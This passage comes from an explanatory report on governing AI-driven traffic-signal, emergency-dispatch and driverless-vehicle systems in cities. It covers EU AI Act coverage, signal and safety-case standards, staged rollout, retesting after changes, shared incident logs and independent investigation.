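| Software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches crews | Yes |
| AI that alerts a call taker to a life-threatening call | Yes |
| Transcription of emergency calls | No |
| Risk forecasts that help commanders position crews in advance | Exempt if they only prepare a decision that people evaluate and confirm |

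The Act would cover traffic-light software only if a national government has designated its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. Two neighbouring cities could therefore buy the same product and have different duties. The guidelines also seem inconsistent, because they exclude systems that merely optimise traffic but include AI that adjusts the lights. The European Commission's page on *Critical Infrastructure* lists gridlock and blocked ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction, which supports the stricter reading.

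A dispatch system does not lose its high-risk label just because a person approves each recommendation. Software that analyses emergency calls to detect cardiac arrest would fall under the Act even though the call taker makes the decision.

These duties do not apply to either listed use until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. It also reports that only one of the technical standards meant to help suppliers comply has appeared, which covers quality management. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the amended Act covers systems already in service before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and describes the timing for public authorities as unclear. A city that buys in 2026 should write the high-risk requirements into the contract instead of relying on the law. Driverless cars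 come mainly under vehicle legislation.

Standards for signal equipment are older and narrower. CEN's standard addresses missing reds, conflicting greens, wrong sequences and wrong timing at a controller, and leaves some details to national bodies. A companion standard, *Road traffic signal systems*, covers design, testing, installation and maintenance, including signals that work with other systems such as railway signalling. In the United States, FHWA gives highway agencies some freedom in how they prevent conflicting signals. Some agencies accept as a safeguard a worker who operates a temporary signal by hand and can step in if it malfunctions.

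The main safety-case standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Developers who follow it write a structured argument supported by evidence, obtain an independent assessment, and take measurements after launch that would reveal a false claim in the argument. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. US federal guidance from 2017 likewise invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not require them to.

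A less-noticed US rule may help a city more. It requires a systems engineering analysis for intelligent transport projects that use federal highway money. The analysis must identify the participating agencies, their roles and the testing procedures, and the underlying regional plan must list the information that systems exchange. That list is a good basis for an inventory, but it might omit two systems that affect each other only through a queue, because they exchange no information.

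None of these rules clearly requires anyone to assess the combined systems. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. That might cover dispatch software and a signal system designed together to get an ambulance through traffic. It probably does not cover a navigation app, a taxi fleet and a signal optimiser that different companies built for different purposes and that interact only on the street.

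The city therefore has to assign the task itself. The natural owner of a safety case is the organisation that introduces the change, in this example the traffic department. The department needs contracts that require the other operators to supply evidence, and one named official who can block the launch. The reviewer should not report to the project's manager or depend on the supplier for future work.

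### Releasing the new control in stages

The first stage is a trial in which the predictive software receives live data and calculates green times but does not control the signals. Engineers record how often the guard would reject those times and what the software does when a detector fails. After a month, they should know whether its forecasts match the traffic that arrives.

This trial cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the proposed timings never affect drivers or navigation apps. The next stage therefore gives the software real control of four junctions, away from railway crossings and hospital entrances, with an engineer on duty. Alternating daily between the new software and the stored plan, as Google did in its routing trial, makes the comparison fairer. But drivers may carry habits from one day to the next, so a later stage should run the software continuously for several weeks.

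The city should decide in advance how much evidence it needs from each stage. About 300 ambulance crossings without a late green would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are late. If each of the four junctions has three crossings a day, that takes 25 days. With twenty junctions it would take only five days, but those days might all be dry and quiet, so the stage should also have a minimum length.

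Returning a junction to its stored plan must be easier than moving to the next stage. The duty engineer or the ambulance dispatcher should be able to return any junction to its stored plan without asking the supplier or a committee. Moving to the next stage should require the official who owns the safety case to sign it again.

### Testing again when something changes

The case describes systems that keep changing after its approval. The contracts should require every operator to announce changes in advance, and the city should decide beforehand which tests each kind of change triggers:

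| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A navigation provider gains users or reacts faster | Total reaction against the stability limit |
| The taxi fleet grows or receives new driving software | Network loss, request surge and retrieval |
| The dispatch service updates its software | Busy-day replay and emergency requests to signals |
| The supplier retrains the signal software | Faulty data, overload and the plan guard |
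| Engineers change lanes or crossing times | Queue space, detection distance and railway timing |
| A control room loses staff or changes contractor | Override drill |

Nobody can repeat every test each time a company updates an app. Automated replays can check small updates overnight, while larger changes need a joint test. An urgent security repair may have to go in before testing, and the city can then run stored plans at its most sensitive junctions until the tests are complete.

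Some changes are not announced, so the city also needs measures that show when an assumption in the safety case is failing, before anybody gets hurt. Collisions are too rare and come too late for this. If the case assumes that remote assistance staff can answer 30 requests a minute, the fleet operator should report its busiest minute each week, and a peak of 20 should lead to a review. The city could also track the longest wait of any ambulance at a signal, the smallest time margin at each railway crossing and the number of times the plan guard intervened.

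The guard may step in more often because engineers have made it stricter, not because danger has grown. Somebody has to look at each warning, write down its cause and decide whether the safety claim still holds.

### Shared logs and independent investigation

After an incident, investigators need to put the operators' records in time order, so the clocks have to agree closely. Suppose a signal accepts an ambulance's request and extends the main road's green three seconds later, against the rules. If the software that orders extensions has a clock five seconds slow, its log places the extension two seconds before the request. It then looks as if the controller acted correctly and the crew asked too late.

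The logs should also record the software version, the data each system used, the commands it sent and any human attempt to intervene. A shared incident number lets investigators match records across companies. Location data can identify passengers and patients, so the agreement has to limit who may see the data and for how long. It should also require companies to preserve their logs as soon as the city asks.

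After San Francisco's blackout, the city and Waymo disagreed about how many cars first responders had moved. An operator's own report is useful evidence, but both the operator and the city that allowed the service have an interest in the outcome. Public databases do not provide the missing independent account. For example, the OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* is a machine-written summary that can alert other cities to the event but cannot establish why the cars stopped.

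In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate serious accidents independently, but it does not investigate every traffic jam that delays an ambulance. A city could agree with its operators that an outside investigator will look into any delay of more than five minutes to an emergency crew and any event that stops more than ten driverless vehicles. Operators could correct factual errors in the report but not veto its findings.

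The investigator can reuse the diagram of controllers and feedback that the city drew for its hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe CAST, a companion method to STPA in which the investigator works backwards from an accident, looking for every control that failed to prevent it. If the investigator finds a connection missing from the diagram, the team adds it and repeats the analysis for every junction where the same connection exists.
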